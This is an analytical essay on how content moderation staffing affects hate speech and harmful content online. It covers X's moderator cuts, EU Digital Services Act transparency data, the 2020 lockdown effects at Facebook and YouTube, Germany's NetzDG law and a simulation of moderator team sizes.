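The median for posts may partly reflect the speed of software. According to Digiday, users filed 224 million reports of all kinds in the first half of 2024. Even if X still had its 2,294 moderators from late 2023, each would have had to close more than 500 reports a day, seven days a week. Many reports concern the same post, and software must close a large share of the rest. A platform could therefore lose many reviewers and keep a short median even as reports that need a person wait much longer.

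### What X did with the reports

Twitter found a violation in 0.86% of Australian reports of hateful conduct before the takeover and 0.75% afterwards. eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated reports, which is fair given how low both figures are, although the share fell by about an eighth.

The steady share of reports upheld is some evidence that the quality of decisions did not collapse, because a team that had started rejecting everything to clear its queue would have upheld far fewer. But the share also depends on what people report. If users began reporting more posts that clearly broke the rules, a steady share would mean that moderators were missing more of them.

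There is some reason to suspect this. Reports upheld per day rose only about 7%, while Hickey and colleagues found 49% more hateful posts in English over roughly the same months. The comparison is rough because one figure is Australian and the other is worldwide. But softer penalties shouldn't affect it, since X was counting the violations it found, whatever it then did about them.

The percentages also can't show whether the old team was good at its job. It rejected more than 99% of Australian reports, so either users report a lot of content that is within the rules, or moderators were already missing a lot of violations. An independent reviewer would have to recheck a sample of the rejected reports to tell which.

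The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its own tests by reporting posts that its researchers judged hateful. In a test published in June 2023, Twitter failed to act on 99% of reported posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid verification service. In a second test, published that September, X had not removed 86% of 300 posts one week after the Center reported them.

These are poor results for a company whose median response time was 12 hours. But neither test included posts reported before the takeover, so the results can't show a decline. They also rely on the Center's judgment of which posts broke the rules, and they would count a post as still up even if X had labelled it and shown it to fewer people. The improvement from 99% to 86% doesn't mean much, because the first test covered only paying subscribers.

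A test with Russian propaganda avoids some of these problems, because EU sanctions make the material illegal regardless of X's own rules. Two research groups, Science Feedback and Alliance4Europe, flagged 125 such posts, and X removed one, according to The Brussels Times' *Musk's platform X defies EU laws, permits 99% of illegal Russian content*. Softer penalties for hate speech can't explain that result, but a lack of staff or of willingness to remove the posts could.

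X acts on many user reports of allegedly illegal posts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to provide a channel for such reports and to publish figures on moderation. Between April and September 2024, X received 33,861 reports from Germany about illegal or harmful speech. It responded to 17,150 by blocking the content within Germany and to 964 by removing it worldwide, and it rejected 15,248. The median response time was 1.1 hours.

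X acted on about half of these notices, compared with under 1% of the earlier Australian reports. People who file a legal notice are probably more selective than people who press the ordinary report button, and X risks fines if it ignores a notice. The gap between the two channels is far larger than any change in the Australian figures after the staff cuts.

### Penalties and suspensions

Stray counted a 98% fall in suspensions for hateful conduct between early 2022 and late 2024. Softer penalties could explain the fall, but so could staff cuts, because a smaller team finds fewer offenders. Either could also explain the results of the Center's tests.

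X's European figures help to separate them. Between April and September 2024, X took these actions in the EU:

| Action by X in the EU | Number |
|---|---|
| Labels restricting the reach of hateful posts | 383,000 |
| Removals of hateful posts | 3,150 |
| Suspensions for hateful conduct | 620 |
| Suspensions for violent speech, after user reports | 17,900 |
| Suspensions for abuse and harassment, after user reports | 53,200 |

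X found hundreds of thousands of hateful posts and labelled about 99% of them. Over the same six months, its reviewers suspended tens of thousands of accounts for other offences, so they could have suspended more than 620 for hateful conduct if the company had wanted them to. X's choice to label posts rather than suspend accounts therefore probably explains most of the fall in suspensions. X may now count some suspensions for hateful conduct under abuse and harassment, which would make the true fall smaller than 98%.

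The cuts may still have affected how well X chose what to label. Software applied 71% of the hateful conduct labels without human review. When European users appealed, X reversed 46% of labels of all kinds and 9% of removals. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so 46% is not the share of all labels that were wrong. But a gap that wide suggests that X applied labels much less carefully than it removed posts.

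### Moderator counts since 2023

The DSA reports also show how the number of moderators at X changed after May 2023. X had 2,294 moderators in November 2023, according to Social Media Today, and 1,275 in 2024, according to X's own report. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government analysis of eight social media platforms by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, gives a figure for the second half of 2025.

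| Date | X's moderators | Change since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2,720 | |
| May 2023 | 2,356 | −13% |
| November 2023 | 2,294 | −16% |
| April to September 2024 | 1,275 | −53% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,059 | −61% |

X gave the first two figures to Australia. Joining them to the European series seems reasonable, because X states that the moderators in its European report work on posts worldwide. The counts for May and November 2023 are also nearly the same, as they should be if they describe one workforce.

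Hickey and colleagues measured an increase in hate speech on X using data that end in June 2023, when X still had 87% of its moderators. The increase came after deep cuts to engineers and public policy staff but only a small cut to moderators. X lost more than half of its remaining moderators after June 2023, too late to have caused the increase, and no comparable outside measurement exists for that later period.

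The last fall in the table, from 1,275 to 1,059, is the least certain because part of it could come from a change in counting. Platforms used different report formats until the EU standardised them from July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

Some of X's figures are inconsistent. Its 2024 report gives a total of 1,275 moderators, but the table of how long they have been in their roles adds up to 1,329. In the second half of 2025, X listed 1,088 English speakers but only 1,059 moderators. These errors are too small to affect the trend, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables closely.

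### Languages

The EU has 24 official languages. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati compared how many of them each platform's moderators could work in, and how often each platform acted on content that users reported as illegal:

| Platform | EU languages covered | Moderators | Actions per 100 reported items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 23 | 7,704 (shared with Instagram) | 9 |
| Instagram | 23 | 7,704 (shared with Facebook) | 19 |
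| YouTube | 23 | no total given | 53 |
| TikTok | 22 | 3,674 | 30 |
| Snapchat | 13 | 1,430 | 44 |
| LinkedIn | 12 | 1,460 | 32 |
| X | 9 | 1,059 | 64 |
| Pinterest | 8 | 424 | 17 |

X acted on reports most often, although only Pinterest disclosed a smaller total number of moderators. Facebook acted least often despite having by far the largest workforce. The number of moderators is therefore a bad predictor of how often a platform acts. The figures don't show which actions were correct, and Facebook's users may report more content that is legal, so X isn't necessarily the better moderator.

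A language can also count as covered when only one moderator speaks it. This was true of four of X's nine languages (Bulgarian, Greek, Irish and Italian), and one person can't cover nights, weekends and holidays. X had nobody who could moderate in Danish, Dutch, Polish or Swedish.

X's 2024 figures don't show slower responses in those countries. The median response time to Danish notices about illegal or harmful speech was 1.6 hours, although X had no moderators who spoke Danish. In France it was 5.6 hours, although 67 moderators had French as their primary working language. Some Danish users presumably reported posts in English, and reviewers can use machine translation. A quick response also doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the post. The moderators in the Knin case spoke Croatian and still misjudged the video about 40 times.

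Appeals against removals took longer, and the link between staffing and response times was only slightly clearer. The median time was about two weeks in Finland, Italy and the Netherlands, where X had at most one moderator for each country's main language, and 1.3 hours in Spain. But it was nearly eight days in Germany, although X had 69 German-speaking moderators, and under four hours in Denmark.

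By late 2025, unresolved appeals had become the strongest sign of strain in X's figures. X received about 105,000 complaints a month about its moderation decisions in the EU, and 74,400 of them (71%) had no decision, according to data compiled by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The share was 6% at YouTube, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok listed no undecided complaints. Twitter had cut its global appeals team in January 2023, nearly three years before this backlog, so a connection is plausible but unproven. X may also have chosen to leave some kinds of complaint unanswered.

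Raw counts of moderators per language can mislead because people post more in some languages than in others. Meta has 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators and two Latvian-speaking ones, but most of the world's Spanish speakers live outside Europe. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* divides the DSA counts of six companies by separate estimates of how much content each language accounts for. By this measure, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators than English. The smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language.

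*Trading nuance for scale* points out that the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate. Outsiders can learn that TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 between 2023 and 2025, but not whether it then removed fewer posts in Danish.

### What a moderator count leaves out

The number of moderators doesn't show how many hours they work. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati warns that few platforms state whether their moderators work full time or only a few hours a month, and that some count a person who speaks three languages three times. Companies also revise their numbers. Meta first reported 6 Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023 and later changed that to 25, although the figures show no hiring in the meantime.

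Experience varies just as much. About a third of X's moderators in 2024 (422 people) had been in their current role for less than a year, while 47 had been in theirs for seven years or more. X had about 1,000 fewer moderators than in the previous November. Considerably more than 1,000 experienced people had left, unless most of the 422 newcomers had moved from other roles within the company.

Regional figures are especially hard to interpret because contractors in one region often review posts from another. In May 2023, 80% of X's moderators were in the Asia-Pacific region, but that figure reflects where contractors had their offices and is weak evidence of how well X served users in Indonesia or Japan.

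The European counts also leave out engineers, policy writers and investigators, so a company could dismiss all of them and still report the same number of moderators. The deepest cut at X, from 279 safety engineers to 55, is public only because the Australian regulator asked specifically about engineers.

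## When the moderators left but the rules stayed: the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent their content moderators home because of COVID-19. The job is often difficult or impossible to do from home, according to Gerrard's *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (2020).

The 2020 lockdowns are a cleaner test of what moderators contribute than the takeover of Twitter. The offices closed for a reason unrelated to content, no company changed hands, and most of the rules stayed the same. Managers also couldn't limit the cuts to areas where they expected little trouble.

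During the 2020 lockdowns, platforms lost the use of many moderators, while their engineers kept extending the software that partly replaced those moderators. Almost the reverse happened at X, which by May 2023 had lost 80% of its safety engineers but only 13% of its moderators. The lockdowns are therefore poor evidence of what happens when engineers leave.

### What else changed

People spent more time online, and more of them were in distress. Gerrard writes that calls to British mental health charities such as SANE and Anxiety UK had risen 200% by the start of May. Three French groups, including the Jewish students' union UEJF, searched Twitter for a list of slurs. They found 4,715 hateful tweets in the first six weeks of lockdown, up from 3,278 in the six weeks before (UEJF's *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020)).

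User reports increased too. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, received 44,809 public reports between 23 March and 9 July. That was about 50% more than a year earlier, according to the charity's *‘Definite jump’ as hotline sees 50% increase in public reports* (2020).

With a full staff, more harmful posts and more reports should have led to more removals. Where removals fell instead, a lack of harmful posts is unlikely to be the reason.

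The size of the staff loss is unknown because Facebook (now Meta) said only that its review capacity had shrunk and that it had since brought many reviewers back online from home. Nobody can therefore use its figures to calculate the effect of losing a given number of moderators.

### Facebook and Instagram

The quarterly figures come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Acting on a post usually means removing it or covering it with a warning.

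| Posts acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Facebook, suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Facebook, graphic violence | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Facebook, organised hate groups | 4.7 million | 4.0 million | −15% |
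| Facebook, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Instagram, graphic violence | 2.8 million | 3.1 million | +11% |
| Facebook, terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Instagram, hate speech | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |

Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, blamed the lack of reviewers for the falls in removals of self-injury and child exploitation content. He explained in a blog post that people both judge this material and help improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies (Rosen, 2020). One missing human decision can therefore leave many copies up. For example, if a reviewer would have confirmed 100 images and software would have found 20 copies of each, 2,100 images stay up without that reviewer.

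Self-injury is also hard for software to recognise. Gerrard describes people discussing depression through joke accounts, and users adding letters to a banned hashtag to get around the ban. Facebook had promised to keep people working on suicide and self-injury, yet actions in this category fell the most. Rosen said reviewers still dealt with the most harmful posts first. If so, the 79% drop overstates the increase in harm.

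The figures for self-injury on Facebook itself are weak evidence because they had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million between the last quarter of 2019 and the first of 2020, mostly before the offices closed. Instagram's figures had been rising, so their sudden fall is harder to attribute to an existing trend.

Mislabelling accounts for some of the drop. Facebook had removed some self-injury posts as graphic violence, and it corrected the records once it had regained some reviewers, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). The combined total for the two categories, which this mislabelling doesn't affect, fell 41% on Facebook, from 27.1 million to 16.0 million, and about 18% on Instagram, from 4.1 million to 3.4 million. Instagram's real drop in the self-injury category may therefore have been much smaller than 79%, but mislabelling between these two categories can't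 explain all of it.

*Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) shows that Instagram's numbers recovered in the third quarter, with actions rising to 1.3 million on self-injury content and 1.0 million on child exploitation. Actions fell when reviewers left and rose when some returned, as one would expect if reviewers were the cause, but Facebook had also improved its software and broadened its rule on graphic self-injury images. Review capacity was still below normal, so Instagram evidently didn't need every reviewer back to reach its earlier totals.

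None of these figures measure how much harmful content people saw. Facebook could not calculate the prevalence of graphic violence or adult nudity that spring because it put removing content ahead of measuring it. For self-injury, it gave only an upper limit, less than 0.05% of views, so even a large rise could have stayed below that limit.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, provides some evidence from outside the companies. Its analysts kept working as normal, but the number of child sexual abuse pages taken down fell from 14,947 to 1,498 in about a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *89% Reduction in Removal of Child Sexual Abuse Webpages During #COVID19* (2020). The charity blamed reduced staffing at technology companies and police forces. The count covers web pages generally, so the drop can't be attributed to any one platform. It may also overstate the lasting damage,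 because pages that took a few weeks longer than usual to remove would be missing from the first month's total even if they all eventually came down.

### Hate speech and the missing appeals

Hate speech removals rose instead, because Facebook's software did more of the work. Rosen credited better detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%, and on Instagram from 45% to 84%.

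More removals are an improvement only if most of them are correct, and Facebook had largely lost its ability to check. Appeals dropped to zero on Instagram and nearly to zero on Facebook. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, but Facebook did not promise to review it again.

EFF, an American digital rights group, compared what happened to removed posts before and after the moderators left. In the first quarter of 2020, user appeals led Instagram to restore 16,200 posts it had removed as child nudity or exploitation. In the second quarter, it restored 10. If moderators and software had made mistakes at the same rate as before, about 7,800 wrongly removed posts would have stayed down.

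A low number of restored posts can make moderation look more accurate than it is. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook claims hate speech amounts to around 0.1pc of content viewed*, Facebook's removals for hate speech quadrupled between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2020, while the number of posts it reinstated fell from 665,000 to 14,800. The reinstated share fell from 12% to under 0.1%. Software improved in those months, but it is unlikely to have improved by a factor of more than 100, and the loss of appeals is a much more likely cause.

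Facebook did find some errors without appeals. It restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The 533,000 posts were 6% of all terrorism removals that quarter, so the software had made mistakes on a large scale.

UEJF and its partners also tested how the platforms handled reported hate speech during lockdown. Twitter removed 126 of 1,110 tweets within three to five days, and Facebook removed 53 of 78 posts. The groups were suing Twitter, and their subtotals add up to 1,222 tweets rather than 1,110. They had no removal rate from before the lockdown, so the test can't show that Twitter had got worse. In their lawsuit, a Paris appeals court upheld an order that Twitter disclose how it fights hate speech, DW reported.

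### YouTube's choice

YouTube described its options more openly than Facebook did. In YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company wrote that it had to choose between "potential under-enforcement or potential over-enforcement". An invented example shows why. Suppose software flags 1,000 videos that it is unsure about, and 400 of them break the rules:

| What the platform does | Harmful videos left up | Acceptable videos removed |
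|---|---|---|
| Accurate reviewers check all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody checks, and the videos stay up | 400 | 0 |
| Nobody checks, and software removes them | 0 | 600 |

Human reviewers make mistakes too, but without them the platform can reduce wrongful removals only by leaving up more videos that break the rules, and vice versa. Better software reduces the number of uncertain cases, so the tradeoff results in fewer errors.

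YouTube let software remove more content. It said removals more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, but the totals in Tubefilter (2020) rose 87%, from 6.1 million to 11.4 million. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy. These removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger minors.

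Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to another Tubefilter (2020) article, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube restored more than 160,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. Known mistakes doubled, from about 7 to 14 per 1,000 removals.

The true number of mistakes was probably much higher. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and they had less reason to appeal than usual because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers cleared "millions" of videos that software had flagged. Many of the 5.3 million additional removals may have been videos that reviewers would have cleared.

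YouTube handled its mistakes better than Facebook did. It put extra staff on appeals, so a creator who objected could get a person to review the video. When reviewers are scarce, assigning some to appeals makes heavy automation less harmful, at least for people who know they can appeal, but it doesn't help users who see harmful posts that the software missed.

In September YouTube began bringing more moderators back. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that the machines could not be as precise as people.

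Moderation software was far weaker in 2020 than in 2026, so the lockdown results can't show how much a platform would lose by sending its moderators home today. The categories that suffer may well have changed too. Newer work such as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates how software and reviewers can share the job, and Meta's current replacement of reviewers is a more direct test of present systems.

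### A law that pushed platforms to moderate more

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was something like the opposite experiment. It took effect in October 2017, with penalties from January 2018. Large social media companies faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to promptly remove illegal hate speech that users had reported. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied how the law affected hateful posts and hate crimes in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*.

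For the online part, they collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". The software Perspective scored each for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers then compared users whom the law should have affected most with everyone else, before and after:

*toxicity of a tweet = effect of the law on exposed users + that user's usual level + that day's usual level + chance*

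The user's usual level accounts for lasting differences between users, and the day's usual level for events that affected everyone that day. In one version, the exposed users were the quarter who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law, and their toxicity fell by 0.073, or 19% of the average. In another, the exposed users were followers of the far-right party AfD, and their toxicity fell by 0.018, or 5%.

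The 5% figure is more reliable than the 19% drop. Selecting people for toxic tweets over-represents those who were tweeting more toxically than usual, which could account for part of the 19% drop. Selecting people by the party they follow largely avoids this problem. Both samples included only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so the declines combine Twitter removing hateful tweets with users writing fewer of them.

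The law does not seem to have driven users away. The number of people visiting the regulated platforms in Germany rose about 8% relative to unregulated sites and other countries.

To measure hate crimes, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, most of them property damage. They compared German municipalities with many AfD Facebook followers per resident to those with few. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards, incidents fell by a further 1% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities) in AfD followers. The researchers controlled for the AfD's vote share, so a general change in right-leaning areas is unlikely to explain the difference.

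The 1% figure may be too low. Most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters, and with so many zeros the paper's coefficient of −0.009 can't be read directly as a percentage. It is a fall of 7% or 8% from the measure's average before the law, which was 0.12.

The researchers also estimated the law's effect nationwide by comparing Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose earlier hate crime figures together matched Germany's. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the synthetic version. Lithuania, an unlikely match for Germany, made up 55% of the mix, but the result held when the researchers left it out.

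It is less clear how the law reduced violence. A survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018 found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, so the researchers suspect that attackers found it harder to organise online. But group attacks were also more common in their data, so an equal percentage fall in both kinds of attack would produce a similar gap.

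In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) state more confidently that the law disrupted the channels that turn hatred into violence. The original study warns against treating its results as blanket support for moderation. It notes that Germany fell from third to seventeenth place in an index of free expression between 2016 and 2020, though the study doesn't establish whether the law was responsible.

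The study is good evidence that stricter moderation can reduce harm offline, but it has no data on staffing. The law changed what companies stood to lose, and they could have responded by hiring more people, improving their software or having the same people make stricter decisions.

Facebook needed few staff to handle formal NetzDG complaints. In the second half of 2018, 63 people handled them alongside other work and removed or blocked 369 posts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. So few removals are unlikely to have prevented hundreds of crimes. If the law reduced crime through Facebook, it probably did so through the company's ordinary moderation or by deterring users. Twitter acted on far more reported items, 28,645 in the first half of 2018, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

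The lockdown figures can't establish a link between staffing and hate crime. Facebook's hate speech removals more than doubled while its reviewers were away, and the clearest losses were in self-injury and child exploitation, which the German study did not examine.

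## How much a given number of moderators can do

The lockdowns couldn't show how much harm a given number of moderators prevents. A rough way to judge this is to compare the number of moderators with the number of posts. Twitter had about 1,500 moderators in 2020, when a report from NYU Stern, a business school, called such numbers "grossly inadequate" for the amount that people posted. But moderators don't need to see most posts. Their effect depends heavily on which posts software sends them, and a simulation can estimate that effect for a team of any size.

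Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford and colleagues ran such a simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They also audited how much hate speech Twitter removed around the time of the takeover.

### What Twitter removed

The audit collected all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 21 September 2022, about ten minutes after users posted them. The researchers drew samples in eight languages and, as a check, in four countries where English dominates. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets, using Twitter's definition of hate speech at the time. The researchers estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages.

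In February 2023, five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

| Type of tweet | Gone after five months |
|---|---|
| Scams | 56% |
| Adult content | 50% |
| All hateful tweets | 20.4% |
| Hateful tweets with explicit violence | 20.0% |

The 20.4% overstates what Twitter did, because users may have deleted some of the tweets themselves. Only 8.6% of hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account that posted them. Hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, depending on how the researchers adjusted for language and for features of the tweet and its author. The gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content.

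Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of the others, but Arabic and Turkish distort this comparison. Twitter suspended 27% of the Arabic accounts in the sample, presumably because many were spam. In the other six languages, it suspended users who had posted a hateful tweet more often than those who hadn't, for example 9.4% against 3.7% in French. The old team therefore seems to have acted against hate speech a little more than the averages suggest, though it still did so rarely.

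Severity and reach made no detectable difference to removal. The sample had only 60 violent hateful tweets, so the test for severity could easily have missed a gap of less than about 15 points. Tweets with more likes and reposts were no more likely to disappear, and possibly less likely. Tweets that all three annotators had agreed were hateful were no more likely to disappear either.

Users posted the tweets five weeks before Musk bought Twitter, and the researchers checked them more than three months after he did, so some removals may have happened under him. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the removals to the old team, reasoning that platforms probably act mostly in the first few weeks and that the new owner cut staff and relaxed enforcement. They also looked for reinstated accounts, which could have made removed tweets visible again. They found 31 among the sampled users, and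 none of the sampled tweets from those accounts was hateful. Their other argument, that the data contained explicit calls for violence, is weaker because it shows only that nobody had removed those tweets in the first ten minutes.

The dates matter less than they seem to, because removals accumulate. If the new management removed some of the 20.4%, the old team had removed less than that by the time it left. The audit could still be unfair to the old team, which had only about six weeks before the layoffs and might have removed more with more time.

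### From moderators to exposure

Software could not have done the job alone. When the researchers set it to catch most of the hate, it also flagged large numbers of acceptable tweets, often ones that were rude without attacking a protected group. But it was fairly good at ranking: about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The simulation uses these scores for triage:

1. Software scores each tweet from 0 to 1 for how hateful it looks.
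2. The simulation multiplies the score by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's early engagement, meaning its likes, replies and reposts in the first ten minutes. Popular tweets move up the queue, and the logarithm stops a few viral ones from dominating it.
3. Moderators work down the queue until they run out of time. The number of tweets they get through is

   *tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet*

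   The researchers assume 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviewers per tweet, so each moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day.
4. Moderators remove every hateful tweet they review. The result is

   *share of exposure prevented = engagement with the hateful tweets reviewed ÷ engagement with all hateful tweets*

To see what happens as a team grows, suppose users post 10,000 tweets a day, the hateful ones attract 1,000 interactions in total, and each moderator can review 100 tweets.

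| Moderator | Place in the queue | Interactions prevented | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–100 | 500 | 50% |
| Second | 101–200 | 250 | 75% |
| Third | 201–300 | 120 | 87% |
| Fourth | 301–400 | 60 | 93% |

Each new moderator starts further down the queue, where fewer tweets are hateful and fewer people see them, so returns diminish.

Real tweets show the same pattern. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier study of the same labelled tweets, found that reviewing the top 1% of a day's tweets would catch 20–40% of the hateful ones in most languages. Catching over 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of tweets. Between those two levels, each additional 1% of tweets reviewed would therefore catch at most another 4 to 7% of the hateful ones on average.

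Exposure to hateful tweets is even more concentrated than the tweets themselves. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. A small team can therefore prevent a good deal of exposure even if it leaves most hateful tweets online.

### What the simulated teams achieved

To estimate the effect of actual staffing, the researchers used the moderator counts that X reported for each language in autumn 2023, about a year after the takeover. They assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech, which was its share of manual decisions in 2024. Teams of that size would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with reported staffing.

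The moderators would have prevented almost nothing in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, so given the overall average, the average for English, French and German must be close to 50%.

Part of the gap comes from where X put its people. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average only 7.5% as many moderators as English, according to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. Software also matters. It was poor at ranking hateful tweets in Arabic, which would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. It did better in Spanish and Portuguese than in English, so the main problem in those two languages is probably the shortage of staff.

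The researchers then calculated what it would cost to prevent 80% of exposure. The figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the wages given in the paper and Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Content | Moderators needed | Cost per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,100* | $66 million* | 1.3% |
| German | 470* | $21 million | 0.4%* |
| All eight languages | 21,665 | $400 million* | 7.9% |

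Tonneau and colleagues conclude that "persistent hate reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". This is persuasive for English but less so for all eight languages together, which would take about eight times as many moderators as Twitter had for all types of content in October 2022. Arabic and Turkish account for much of that number because software is bad at detecting hate in them, which is a technical limit.

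The paper calls moderation affordable partly because it would cost less than the largest possible fines, such as 10% of worldwide revenue under the UK's Online Safety Act. But a company that only wants to save money would compare the cost with the fines it expects to pay. If it thought it had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected loss would be 1% of revenue, less than the 1.3% needed for English moderation.

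The cost estimates are also imprecise. The English estimate relies on only about 56 hateful tweets in the sample used to measure exposure, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.7% of revenue. In the German results, preventing 80% of exposure costs $20.7 million, while reviewing 80% of hateful tweets costs $13.6 million. Preventing exposure should cost less, because moderators can concentrate on popular tweets. A few popular tweets with low hate scores could explain the discrepancy.

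### Wages, speed and mistakes

The researchers assume a wage of $20 an hour for English-language moderators, based on what Facebook paid moderators in the United States in 2019, and adjust it for local purchasing power for other languages, down to $4.53 for Arabic. The English wage is probably too high, since most of X's moderators worked in the Asia-Pacific region in 2023. But the estimates leave out management, training and infrastructure. If these added half to the wage bill, the cost for all eight languages would rise from 7.9% to about 12% of revenue, above the British maximum fine.

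The assumptions about review speed and the number of reviewers per tweet matter more. The estimate assumes that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and that three people review every tweet. According to the paper, many platforms rely on a single reviewer. With one reviewer per tweet and 200 tweets an hour, the number of moderators needed for all eight languages falls by a factor of six, from 21,665 to 3,611, and the cost falls from 7.9% to 1.3% of revenue.

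Faster review by fewer people would presumably lead to more mistakes, which the simulation doesn't model. Its moderators never miss a hateful tweet, but the study's annotators often did. In the paper's breakdown of 423 hateful tweets, all three annotators had flagged 103, two had flagged 151, and only one had flagged the remaining 169, which were classed as hateful after further checks. Moderators who judged tweets as the annotators did and decided by majority vote would leave up 40% of the 423. If those tweets also accounted for 40% of the exposure, the 24.5% would fall to about 15%.

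Moderators would also remove acceptable tweets. Vice reported that Facebook aimed for an error rate below 1%. The 21,665 moderators in the simulation would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, almost none of them hateful, so a 1% error rate would mean about 55,000 wrongful removals a day. If reviewers made mistakes independently, a majority vote among three would reduce this to fewer than 2,000. But reviewers often make the same mistake, as in the Knin case.

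In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), professional reviewers were more accurate overall than every AI model tested at judging whether videos were suitable for advertisers, although some models caught at least as many violations as the reviewers in two categories. Newer models may rank hate speech better than the software in the simulation did, which would reduce the number of moderators needed.

The simulation also uses engagement from the first ten minutes twice, to rank tweets and to measure how much exposure moderators prevent. Moderators can't prevent engagement that has already happened, so the early figure stands in for later engagement. This makes the results too optimistic if many tweets become popular only after ten minutes. On the other hand, real platforms have more information to rank with. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), for example, describes Meta's predictions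 of a post's future views.

### The next hire and the next cut

A team's average value per member is what it achieves divided by its size. Decisions to hire or cut should depend instead on marginal value, which is what changes when one person joins or leaves. In the invented example, four moderators prevent 930 interactions, an average of about 233 each, but the fourth prevents only 60. Someone who used the average to predict the effect of losing the fourth moderator would overestimate it almost fourfold.

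Diminishing returns also limit how much X's loss of moderators could have raised exposure to hate in the simulation. X had 2,294 moderators when it reported the counts behind the 24.5% figure, down from 2,720 in October 2022. The October 2022 team could have prevented at most 29% of exposure, so the cut would have raised exposure by no more than about 6%, assuming it affected all languages equally. The fall to 1,059 moderators by late 2025 would have raised exposure by no more than about 25% from its October 2022 level.

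Those limits suggest that losing moderators explains little of the 49% rise in hateful posts that Hickey and colleagues found by June 2023. But the simulation assumes that users' behaviour stays the same. The German study of NetzDG gives some reason to think that people post more hate when they expect nobody to remove it, in which case cutting moderators would have a larger effect than in the simulation.

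Small cuts can also do a lot of damage when a team is almost fully occupied and has to answer every item. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test staffing changes before making them. In one example, managers consider moving a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas. Total reviewer hours stay at 1,660, but the share spent on reviews rises from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average wait grows about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, because a team with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. Cutting reviewer hours by about 3% would make the original team equally busy, and waits could grow by a similar amount.

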